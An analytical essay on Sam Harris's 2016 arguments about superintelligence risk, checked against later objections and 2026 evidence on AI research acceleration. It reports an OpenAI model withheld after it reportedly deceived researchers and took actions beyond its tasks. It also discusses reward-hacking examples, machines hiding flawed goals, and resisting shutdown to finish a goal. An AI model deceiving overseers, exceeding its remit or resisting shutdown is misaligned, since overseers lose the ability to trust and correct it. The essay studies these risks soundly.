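# Sam Harris on AI risk in The Joe Rogan Experience #804 (2016)

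## The episode, its date and its place before the TED talk

*The Joe Rogan Experience* #804, released on 1 June 2016, is a podcast interview of about four and a half hours in which the comedian Joe Rogan talks with the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris. Most of the conversation is about other things, but near the end they discuss artificial intelligence and what its rise could mean for humanity. Later that month Harris gave a talk of under fifteen minutes on the subject at a TED conference, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, which has since drawn millions of views. In it he argues that people will keep improving their machines until some are far more intelligent than any human, and that nobody yet knows how to do this safely.

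Rogan, who is also an actor and sports commentator, started the show in December 2009. Harris has a degree in philosophy from Stanford and a doctorate in neuroscience from UCLA. He became known for *The End of Faith*, a book against religion, and went on to write about morality, free will and meditation. He also hosts a podcast, now called *Making Sense*. He is not a computer scientist. TheTVDB, an online database of programmes, lists four appearances by Harris on Rogan's show before June 2016, in March 2012, October 2013, September 2014 and April 2015.

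### Four terms

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains. A chess program that can beat every human alive still lacks it, because it can only play chess. Harris has defined the term in two slightly different ways. In the TED talk, he calls it "an ability to think flexibly across multiple domains". In an essay from the year before, he defines it as the ability to learn new concepts and use them in unfamiliar contexts, which puts more emphasis on learning. Either definition suits his purposes, since humans meet both.

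A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Harris uses the word more loosely. In the talk, he asks the audience to imagine a "superintelligent AI" that is no smarter than an ordinary team of researchers at Stanford or MIT but thinks about a million times faster. Whether such a machine fits the stricter definition depends on whether speed counts as a form of intelligence, and Harris clearly treats it as one.

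An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The latter includes futures in which people survive but never regain control over what happens to them. Harris does not use the phrase in the talk, but he speaks of AI destroying us or inspiring us to destroy ourselves. He also worries about mass unemployment and extreme inequality, which would be terrible but not necessarily existential.

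Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Harris comes close to the term when he calls for building AI "in a way that is aligned with our interests". But intentions and interests can differ, since a machine might do exactly what its owners intend and leave everyone else worse off. Harris discusses such a case when he imagines a perfectly obedient machine arriving under the current economic system.

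### The order of events

The episode is securely dated to 1 June 2016. TheTVDB gives that date, and a listener, Grania Spingies, described the whole conversation in a blog post on 7 June, so the episode was certainly out by then. TheTVDB is less reliable on length. It lists #804 at 150 minutes, but it lists the same figure for nearly every episode of the show's early years, which looks like a default setting. Spingies puts the length at four and a half hours.

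The talk has a more confusing history because TED filmed it in one season and published it in another. TED (2016) announced on 29 March that its new conference, TEDSummit, would run from 26 to 30 June in Banff, in the Canadian Rockies. Garule (2016), in *Wikipedia edit-a-thon at TEDSummit 2016, Banff, Canada*, a notice for a workshop at the event, gives the same dates and place. Christopher McGoey, a student writing on a law school blog at York University in Toronto, dates Harris's talk to 29 June. He does not give a source, but the date falls within the conference and would mean that Harris spoke exactly four weeks after the episode came out. The conference dates alone put the gap between 25 and 29 days.

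TED released the recording online three months after filming it. TheTVDB's page for *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016) dates the release to 29 September. The next day, *Sam Harris Asks If We Can Control AI* (2016), on the technology site 33rd Square, reported that TED had "finally released the long awaited talk". TED's newsletter *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), sent on 1 October, lists the talk as filmed in June and posted in September. A week later, Davey (2016) called the talk "recently released" in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, a summary published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

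The video reached YouTube later again. Glasp's *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (2016), a page that summarises the YouTube version, dates the upload to 19 October. Two days after that the robotics site Robohub presented the talk to its readers with a link to YouTube, in a post by Payne (2016), *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*

The online dates therefore make the gap between the episode and the talk look much longer than it was. The talk appears to follow the episode by twenty weeks if dated from its YouTube upload, and by seventeen if dated from its posting on TED's own site. The real interval left Harris little time to try out loose thoughts on Rogan and then develop them into a lecture, as the longer gap might suggest he did. TED had also named him among the confirmed participants nine weeks before the episode came out.

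That announcement is limited evidence because it named 111 people, only about half of whom were to give major talks, and did not give Harris's subject. It mentioned workshops on the ethics of artificial intelligence but did not name their leaders. Still, a speaker with a fourteen-minute slot four weeks away has probably settled on his topic, so Harris was most likely already preparing the talk when he spoke with Rogan.

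The delay was also not standard for the conference. According to TED's list of published talks, several TEDSummit talks went online in July 2016, including one by the refugee scholar Alexander Betts on the Brexit vote. The release date of a TEDSummit talk is therefore very weak evidence of when the speaker gave it.

### What Harris and Rogan talked about

The best written guide to the episode is *Marathon Man* (Spingies, 2016), which appeared on the blog *Why Evolution Is True* six days after the release. Spingies calls it a rough guide and sorts the subjects by hour.

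| Hour | Subjects, as Spingies lists them |
|---|---|
| First | Vegetarianism, consciousness, neuroscience |
| Second | Bioethics, future technologies, super-bugs, antibiotics, disease, self-driving cars |
| Third | Trump and Clinton |
| Fourth | Boxing, martial arts, zoos, wildlife preservation, population growth, eliminating poverty, wealth inequality, the rise of artificial intelligence |

The show opens with vegetarianism, and that hour covers only two other subjects. Another hour is entirely about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, who were then running in the November 2016 presidential election. Artificial intelligence is the last of eight items in the final entry, after boxing and zoos.

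Spingies does not say when the AI segment starts or how long it lasts, but both can be roughly estimated from her figures. The episode ran for four and a half hours and she labels only four hours, so her last entry presumably covers everything after the third hour, about ninety minutes. AI shared those ninety minutes with seven other subjects, so it probably took up well under a third of the episode, perhaps anywhere from ten to forty-five minutes. If her order follows the conversation, the segment came at the end, quite possibly in the last half hour. AI may also have come up earlier in passing, since the second hour included future technologies and self-driving cars.

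Her list places wealth inequality directly before AI. Harris connects the two in the TED talk, warning that the profits of very capable machines could go to a handful of trillionaires. One subject may have led to the other on Rogan's show as well, but a list of topics is not enough to establish that.

In the first comment under Spingies's post, a reader complains that the news site Raw Story had already turned a remark Harris made about Trump into a misleading article, and people argue in the replies about how Harris said he would vote. A larger group of comments is about whether Rogan is a good interviewer. Only one thread among these early reactions discusses AI. A reader suspects that the feared kind of AI would run into physical limits, perhaps even the laws of thermodynamics, and another answers that such a system would be rewriting its own code, which has little to do with physical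 growth. Neither quotes Harris or Rogan on the subject.

There is little written record of the AI segment. Only the recording, which Spingies linked to on YouTube, or a transcript of it could supply the wording, the exact start and length, or Rogan's replies. Her summary is good evidence that the two men discussed AI late in the episode and that they covered its implications for humanity as well as the technology, but it includes none of Harris's reasoning. It also doesn't mention the coming TED talk, though an outline this brief would probably have left out a passing remark about a conference in Banff.

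The TED talk has a full transcript, so readers can check every line. Harris gave it in Banff four weeks after the episode, which makes it strong evidence of what he believed when he spoke to Rogan but much weaker evidence of what he said on the show. In the talk, for example, he worries that machines might treat people as people treat ants, without hatred and without much hesitation when the ants are in the way. He may well have used the same comparison with Rogan, but the talk is the secure source for it.

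### How Harris came to the subject

Harris had published the core of his argument before he spoke to Rogan in June 2016 or gave his TED talk. Edge, a website that asks scientists and writers one question a year, asked in 2015 what they thought about machines that think. The reply by Harris (2015), *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, which Edge dates to 7 June of that year, begins with the claim that superhuman machines look increasingly likely. He writes that people need only keep producing better computers, and that they will do so unless some catastrophe stops them. He adds that matter can clearly produce general intelligence, because "the 1,200 cc of salty porridge inside our heads" has done it. He makes both points again in the TED talk a year later, though there he refers to atoms instead of porridge.

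It is harder to establish what first drew Harris to the subject. The most direct evidence concerns Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX and a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI. Harris was a guest on a podcast about technology companies in February 2017, and the show notes, This Week in Startups' *Sam Harris on threat of AI, chasm btwn insiders & public* (2017), call AI "his most recent obsession" and trace it to an initial conversation with Musk. This is a producer's paraphrase, and the notes do not date the conversation. If it did start Harris's interest, the Edge essay shows that the two must have spoken by June 2015, a year or more before the episode.

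A second possible influence is *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines far more capable than humans could escape human control. This influence is plausible but undocumented. The book came out the year before Harris's essay, and the two men share much of the same concern. The EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, lists Bostrom among the guests on Harris's podcast, but that conversation dates from March 2019, too late to explain an interest already visible in 2015. In the TED talk, Harris credits the mathematician I. J. Good with the idea of an "intelligence explosion" and borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but he does not mention Bostrom.

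Harris may have already raised AI on Rogan's show before #804. His previous appearance was #641, which TheTVDB dates to 29 April 2015, less than six weeks before the date on the Edge essay. Given the timing, AI could have come up then, but the database entry has nothing about what they discussed, so this is unconfirmed.

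## Why Harris expected superintelligence to be built

In the TED talk, Harris tells the doubters in his audience that they must find something wrong with at least one of three assumptions. Slightly shortened from the transcript of the TED talk, they are:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Humans do not stand on a peak of intelligence, and probably not anywhere near one.

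He argues that if all three hold, people will eventually build machines far more intelligent than themselves. He ends the talk by calling this "building some sort of god".

Brains are physical things that produce general intelligence by processing information, so a machine could presumably do it too. If people keep improving their machines, as Harris expects, they should eventually build one. These two claims still allow for machines that catch up with humans and then stall because there is little further to go. Harris therefore needs his third claim, that humans are not near the peak of intelligence. He omits it at one point in the talk, where he derives "some form of superintelligence" from the other two alone, but includes it in his closing summary.

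No written account of the episode, the summary by Spingies included, attests any of these steps.

### Why the pace does not matter to the argument

Harris asks the audience to picture two doors. Behind the first, progress in building intelligent machines stops for good. He can think of few things that would stop it: a nuclear war, a global pandemic, an asteroid or, he jokes, Justin Bieber becoming president. Any such event would have to prevent people from improving their technology "permanently, generation after generation". Behind the second door, the machines get better every year until they are smarter than the people who built them.

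Harris sets no deadline, so his argument doesn't depend on a particular rate of progress. He says that "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". The argument doesn't require exponential growth to continue, nor Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. When AI researchers reassure the public that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years off, Harris calls this a non sequitur because it would still arrive.

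Harris's argument is nearly right, but "any progress" is too strong. If machines started 100 points short of human ability on some scale, gained 40 points in the first year, and then gained half as much each year as the year before, they would improve forever without ever gaining a total of 80 points. Harris therefore also has to assume that the gains won't shrink so quickly that machines level off below human ability. That is reasonable, since the human brain shows that physics permits intelligence of that order. But the brain is weaker evidence that engineers will find a way to build such intelligence, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it.

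### What recursive self-improvement adds

In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI helps to build a stronger one. In the talk, Harris says that once machines are smarter than people, "they will begin to improve themselves", and people then risk the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described. This is not one of his three assumptions, and his conclusion doesn't depend on it, because human engineers might slowly build superintelligence by themselves. Self-improvement mainly affects how soon superintelligence arrives, and so how long people have to notice and correct a mistake.

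Whether an explosion follows depends on two opposing effects. A better system does research faster, but discoveries also tend to get harder, because researchers make the easy ones first. Suppose the first generation takes twelve months to build. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, the total (12 + 6 + 3 and so on) never exceeds 24 months, so any number of generations would fit into two years unless some other limit intervened. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, AI is still improving AI, but progress slows. Harris says only that people "risk" an explosion, which is about all he can claim without knowing which case applies.

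Harris also expected machines to start improving themselves only after they had become smarter than the people who built them. By 2026, AI systems were speeding up AI research, though no one had yet built a superintelligence.

### Twenty thousand years in a week

Harris argues that machines could exceed people "by virtue of speed alone". He imagines a machine that only matches a team of university researchers in ability but runs on electronic circuits, which he says are about a million times faster than biochemical ones. In one week it could do work that would take the team a million weeks, or about 19,000 years, which Harris rounds up to 20,000.

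The figure of a million is fair for switching speed, since neurons fire at most several hundred times a second and transistors can switch billions of times. But nobody can work out how fast a machine thinks from the speed of its circuits alone. The brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, and a computer may need an enormous number of operations to match what they do together in one step.

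Fast thinking also doesn't always produce useful results quickly. A machine trying to prove a theorem might get through the 19,000 years of "intellectual work" Harris describes. But a machine trying to cure Alzheimer's disease, one of his own hopes for AI, would have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond, and it might need data that nobody has collected yet.

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, have applied economists' models of such limits to AI research. Thomas Kwa considers the most restrictive case, in which the work that AI does not speed up is a strict bottleneck. Output then has a fixed ceiling, however fast the rest becomes. If the slow part originally took half the time, output can at most double. Ajeya Cotra (2026) uses a less restrictive model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She treats labour and computing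 power for experiments as equally important and lets each partly make up for a shortage of the other. The pace of discovery then rises with the square root of labour, so four times the labour gives twice the pace.

Cotra was thinking of speed-ups of around tenfold, and no one should trust her formula at a million. As an illustration, though, it shows how much Harris's figure depends on the kind of work:

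| Assumption about the work | Overall speed-up | What one week is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking is all there is to it | 1,000,000 times | About 19,000 years |
| Thinking and experiments matter equally, and each can partly replace the other | 1,000 times | About 19 years |
| Half the original time goes on experiments that nothing can speed up | Just under 2 times | About two weeks |

Even the middle row would leave human supervisors far behind. The last would be a very good research assistant.

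### The energy objection

In June 2016, a reader raised thermodynamics under Spingies's summary. Another reader answered that such a system would only be rewriting its own code, and compared this to learning the piano, since nobody breaks a law of physics by going from hopeless to brilliant. The first reader was not satisfied and replied that engineers could probably build an Iron Man suit today, but it would run out of energy in about ten seconds.

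Both have a point. Better code does get more thinking out of the same electricity, up to a limit, but faster thinking takes more power. The human brain uses about 20 watts, according to a speaker on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A machine as efficient as the brain and a million times faster would need 20 megawatts, and ten of them would need 200, which large data centres already draw. If each machine used a thousand times more energy per thought than a brain does, the ten would need 200 gigawatts, more than almost any country consumes. Thermodynamics therefore does not rule out Harris's machine, but the electricity supply could easily keep it well below a million times human speed.

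### Is intelligence one scale?

Harris says that his claim about information processing is "a little bit more than an assumption", and he points out that machines already beat people at many narrow tasks. The claim is only about intelligence, so someone who is sure that a computer could never be conscious can still accept it. Rejecting it would require believing that the brain's intelligence depends on something no machine could reproduce, and nobody has identified such a thing.

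His claim that humans are not near the peak of intelligence is easier to attack. Harris describes a spectrum with the mathematician John von Neumann above himself and his audience, and a chicken further down, and says that it very likely extends far beyond von Neumann. In 2017 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, objected that intelligence is not a single scale but a mixture of many abilities, which different minds have in different proportions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any mathematician and useless at everything else, so it makes little sense to give it a place on Harris's spectrum. If Kelly is right, intelligence may not have a peak.

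Kelly and Harris discussed the question on Harris's podcast that year. The TED talk already contains the basis for two replies. First, Harris can stop placing intelligence on a single line and keep his conclusion, which requires only a machine that at least matches people in nearly every ability and far exceeds them in many. That comparison makes sense however many abilities there are. Second, the machine in his speed example has the same mixture of abilities as the researchers and only works faster. Kelly's objection does not apply to that case, though the bottlenecks do.

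It would also be a strange coincidence if humans were at the limit of every ability. The speaker on Clearer Thinking mentions that the brain is small and runs on little power, and an engineer designing a computer has neither constraint. Kelly's point still counts against any forecast that machines will overtake people at everything at once. Machines may be far ahead in mathematics and behind in judgement for years, and "superintelligence" would describe them poorly during that time.

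### Will people keep going?

Harris expects AI progress to continue because intelligence is so valuable, and he says "there's no brake to pull". People want to cure cancer, understand their economies and improve climate science, and he thinks they will build whatever helps them do it.

The most detailed outside evidence on what has happened inside an AI company since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic develops the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

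METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests into one score. That score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from other developers. The 1.4 figure could mean that the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

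METR tentatively guesses that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make this reading hard to sustain. Public models still support the broader claim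 of rapid progress, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's own tests of them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They also found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

The case also shows how much bottlenecks limit the gains from faster work. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, estimates that doubling overall progress takes roughly ten times the research labour. Because progress also comes from computing power, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. By her square-root rule, that takes four to nine times the labour, which she raises to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, close to Cotra's figure, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

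Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main rivals, is a second case. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab. By the end of November its Gemini models had recovered enough that the Chinese technology press was asking why. The headline of DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) gives the new chief's answer as recursive self-improvement. This is weaker evidence than METR's assessment because it comes from the company's head, not an outside evaluator.

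Harris's claim that people will keep going hardly depends on the size of the speed-up. Anthropic may have doubled its pace or raised it by only a tenth, and his claim holds either way as long as the work continues. But he was too quick to say that there is no brake. AP (2026) reported METR's findings under a headline that mentioned calls for a slowdown, and Mowshowitz, who finds the situation grim, writes that governments could stop the companies or the companies could choose to stop. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, so people do sometimes reject a technology without a catastrophe forcing them to. Competition makes that much harder with AI, and by November 2026 neither company had stopped.

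The evidence is less informative about superintelligence itself. METR's estimate mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and a system could improve at those for a long time while still needing people to decide which problems are worth solving. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Compounding would mean that each generation of AI takes less time to build than the last, and one year of faster progress at one company is too little evidence to settle whether that will happen.

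## Why Harris thought it could be dangerous without malice

In the TED talk, Harris uses the way people treat ants to explain how a superintelligence could harm people without hating them. People don't hate ants, and sometimes step over them on the pavement. But when ants live where people want to put up a building, the builders kill them "without a qualm" (TED transcript). Harris fears that people will one day build machines that treat humans with the same disregard.

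Harris fears the competence of machines. If they become far more capable than people, he says, "the slightest divergence between their goals and our own" could be fatal. A machine could do serious damage while pursuing almost exactly the goal its makers gave it. It wouldn't have to rebel or turn malevolent, and it makes no difference whether it is conscious. He contrasts this with the film version, in which armies of malicious robots attack.

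The ant comparison shows how great harm can occur without malice. It is a weaker example of extinction, because builders who destroy a nest still leave about 20 quadrillion ants in the world. Engineers also train their machines and can test them, whereas ants had no influence over what humans want.

"Slightest" is too strong as well. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) imagines a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Its goals diverge from ours, but the difference wouldn't kill anyone. A small error in a machine's goals becomes deadly only if the goals leave out something people need to survive and the machine pursues everything else with little restraint.

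### The missing premise

Harris's three assumptions in the talk lead only to superintelligence. To conclude that it would be dangerous, he must also assume that, unless somebody solves alignment first, a very capable system's goals will not match people's closely enough to keep them safe. He hardly defends this assumption in the talk. In his Edge essay, he writes that such a machine "might very well develop goals incompatible with our own" and that controlling it looks difficult. Most of the detailed support for it comes from other people.

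One reason is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, an idea philosophers call the orthogonality thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that a system can be excellent at working out how to achieve its goals even if those goals don't include human welfare.

Training may also give a system the wrong goals. Developers can't write down everything people value, so they reward something they can measure. Thorstad describes a simulated agent that was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Even a sensible reward can lead a system to learn the wrong goal. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to pursue the keys themselves, and it ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Developers may miss such errors because the inner workings of advanced systems are hard to interpret,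 and a system with bad goals might have reason to hide them.

Wrong goals are dangerous only if they bring a machine into conflict with people. The usual argument that they would is that some things, such as staying switched on and having resources, are useful for almost any goal. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves nine others open. If each of the ten is equally likely to be the machine's favourite, it will prefer to stay on nine times out of ten.

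Real developers don't pick goals at random, so the strength of the argument depends on how well they choose. Tarsney defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but he also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks the idea predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, as the kind of machine Harris has in mind would.

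Thorstad accepts that some misalignment will occur and escape notice, but he denies that anyone has shown it will be bad enough for catastrophe. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A machine would have to care remarkably little about such things to disempower humanity for the sake of its other aims. The disagreement seems to be about the severity of misalignment, since there is good evidence that machines will have imperfect goals but much less evidence that they will have goals that would sacrifice everyone.

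### Pinker: why would it want to?

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker answered the same Edge question as Harris. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) argues that people who fear AI project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his view, humans like to dominate because natural selection made them that way, and a designed system need not share that desire.

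The argument that intelligence doesn't bring ambition with it is a good one against a robot revolt, which Harris also rejects. But if that is true, intelligence doesn't bring kindness either, so the argument gives no reason to expect an intelligent machine to care about people.

Harris took a similar view of goals in a 2018 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”*, he said these systems would have no natural goals "apart from the ones we put in there". That is more careful than his Edge essay, in which he expected a true general intelligence to "acquire new values". It also lets him explain why a machine might resist shutdown without having a survival instinct, since one trying to cure Alzheimer's disease can't finish the job if someone turns it off.

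Pinker made a better objection in 2018 in *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science. He considers an AI that floods a town because its only instruction was to maintain the water level behind a dam. He argues that such stories are self-refuting because they require engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but can't understand what an instruction meant.

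Pinker's own distinction between knowing and wanting undermines the point about instructions. A machine may understand what people meant without having the goal of doing it, just as a con man understands what his victims want without trying to provide it. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody at Google would be silly enough to ask for a universe of paperclips. He worries that engineers may find it technically hard to give a system the goal they chose and make it keep that goal.

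The point about testing is harder to answer. Harris says that with an AI able to change itself, "we only have one chance to get the initial conditions right". That could be true of a machine strong enough to conceal its faults or prevent repairs. Developers get many chances with weaker machines, but it is unclear how much they can learn from them about the stronger one. Pinker is too relaxed about the off switch, though. He recalls the film in which an astronaut disables the computer HAL with a screwdriver. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already replied to this sort of reassurance in June 2016, writing in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that people talk of switching the machines off "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility".

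### Andreessen: can it want anything?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-created one of the first popular web browsers, went further than Pinker in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that evolution primed animals to fight for survival, but AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, AI isn't alive, so it doesn't want anything and won't decide to kill anyone. Harris debated Andreessen on his own podcast that year.

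Harris's 2018 answer also applies to this objection, because the Alzheimer's machine has no evolved motives. A chess program doesn't want to win the way a person does, but it will still take an opponent's queen, whether or not we call that "wanting." Andreessen is right that nobody should assume an AI has an animal's drives, but he gives no reason to think that training can't produce a system that pursues a goal persistently and gets in people's way.

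### The model OpenAI held back

These arguments faced a real test in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests.

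Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that, in internal testing, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

This supports a modest version of the missing premise. A leading company tried to build a well-behaved system and got one that deceived its testers, even though it had no evolved drives. This also weakens one piece of Thorstad's evidence. He asked an older model, GPT-4o, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model can give the right answer in conversation and still misbehave when it has a task to finish.

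The case also gives Pinker some support, because OpenAI tested the model, found the fault and kept the product off the market, much as he said engineers would. It would be far more worrying if the tests had missed the fault. The reported behaviour also fell far short of an attempt to disempower humanity.

### If the machine obeys

Harris sees two dangers that would remain even if engineers solved alignment. One is extreme inequality. In the talk he imagines a machine that "behaves exactly as intended" and can design other machines to do any physical work, powered by sunlight, for little more than the cost of raw materials. People could then spend their days playing Frisbee and giving each other massages. But he thinks that under the present economic system, a few trillionaires would more likely appear on magazine covers while everyone else was "free to starve".

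This economic side brought AI into the conversation on Rogan's show. *Sam Harris On Artificial Intelligence* (33rd Square, 2016) reports that Harris answered a question about solving global poverty by going straight to AI, which he called "the ultimate wealth-creation device". He said that in the right political and economic system, it would end the need to work to survive. So the order of topics Spingies gave, from poverty through wealth inequality to AI, reflects how one led to another.

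The 33rd Square post gives no episode number, but it almost certainly concerns #804. It appeared eight weeks after the episode, describes the conversation as recent and mentions AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Harris's previous appearance with Rogan was before that match. The post also quotes him describing a system that rewrites its own code and does "thousands of years of work every day". A system working a million times faster than a human would do about 2,700 years of work a day, so Harris was already using a figure close to the talk's.

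If a machine can do a job for the price of sunlight and raw materials, no employer has a financial reason to pay a person much more. People might still find work, but at wages too low to live on. In the Edge essay, Harris says that no law of economics guarantees jobs whatever the technology. Pinker replies that the jobs won't disappear so quickly, since driving a car is an easier engineering problem than unloading a dishwasher. His objection is about how soon machines will replace workers, so it doesn't apply to a machine that can already do everything.

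Starvation would also require governments to do nothing, which Harris doesn't treat as inevitable. He predicts starvation only "absent a willingness" to share the new wealth. In a separate April interview with Rogan, he expected the rich to give in before people arrived at their compounds with rifles or pitchforks. "Redistribution is the end game," he said, as quoted in The Daily Wire's *Sam Harris*.

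The job losses so far are small. Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count that Fortune reported that December in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in a typical month. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend.

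Neither figure measures AI's whole effect. Layoff counts leave out people whom companies never hired, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The construction jobs may not last once the buildings are finished, and a dismissed graphic designer can't easily take one. We can conclude from these numbers that mass unemployment had not arrived by late 2026, but not what would happen with the machine Harris describes, which nobody has built.

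### Six months and 500,000 years

The other danger is a race to build superintelligence. Harris asks what Russia or China would do if they heard that a Silicon Valley company was about to switch on a superintelligence that could wage war. He calls this "a winner-take-all scenario" because a six-month lead would amount to a lead of 500,000 years "at a minimum".

The figure is half a year multiplied by a million. It holds only if the machine speeds up all the relevant work a million times and its rivals have nothing better than human researchers for those six months. Slow experiments could cut the speed-up to a thousand times, making the same lead worth 500 years, or to just under two times, making it worth less than one year. "At a minimum" is therefore wrong unless the machine improves itself enough to make up for such delays.

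A big lead doesn't guarantee total victory. Suppose a rival switches on an equal machine six months after the leader. After another year, the leader's machine has done 1.5 million years of work and the rival's has done a million, and the rival may have copied some of the leader's results. To win outright, the leader would have to use its head start to stop the rival from catching up.

But governments might act on the fear of such a lead even if the figure is badly wrong. Harris says that "mere rumors" could make people go berserk. Davey says a rival might, for example, attack whoever was on the brink of success. In a race, a developer who spends an extra year on safety may also lose to one who doesn't. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can still accept a delay despite competition. The delay was short, since its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

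### "A long way off"

Harris says AI researchers frighten him most when they try to be reassuring, usually by saying that superintelligence is far off. He quotes one researcher's remark that worrying about AI safety is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Harris's best reply is that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build such a machine safely. If that takes 60 years and the machine arrives in 50, people are already late. If it takes ten, they could wait 40 years before starting. Harris therefore goes too far in dismissing the date, but a distant date is reassuring only if we also know how long the safety work will take.

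Harris borrows an analogy from Russell, in which aliens send a message telling humanity to get ready because they will land in 50 years. People would hardly just wait for them to arrive. But people can decide whether to build the machine, while they have no say in whether the aliens come.

Confident forecasts of delay also have a poor record. Russell recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Pinker gives opposite examples, including nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities, which experts predicted but which never arrived. But his own reassurance has held up poorly. In 2015 he called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow" and promised plenty of time for feedback. Three years later he wrote that he knew of no projects to build a general intelligence, although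 this was already the stated aim of both OpenAI and DeepMind.

### Merging with the machines

Another reassurance is that machines will share people's values because engineers will graft the machines onto human brains. Harris first makes fun of this, saying that people usually settle their safety concerns about a technology "before you stick it inside your head".

His serious reply is that a standalone superintelligence is probably easier to build than one that joins seamlessly with a brain, because the second also requires a complete neuroscience. Developers in a race will build the easier one first. Developments since 2016 support this order. Companies have AI systems that do much of their programming, while brain implants remain mostly experimental devices for people with serious medical conditions. Merging also wouldn't settle whose values prevail, since a dictator who merged with a superintelligence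 would still be a dictator.

### A Manhattan Project for safety

Harris admits that he has no solution. He recommends that more people think about the problem, and he calls for "something like a Manhattan Project", after the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The project would work out how to avoid an arms race and align AI with human interests. He doesn't want it to build the AI itself, which he thinks people will do anyway.

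The scale of the Manhattan Project makes sense if the safety work could take decades. But it is an odd model for avoiding a race, since it was a secret effort to get a weapon before Germany did, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. Safety research would do more good if rivals could read and use it. They would also need a way to check that the others were using it, which would take treaties and inspectors as much as scientists.

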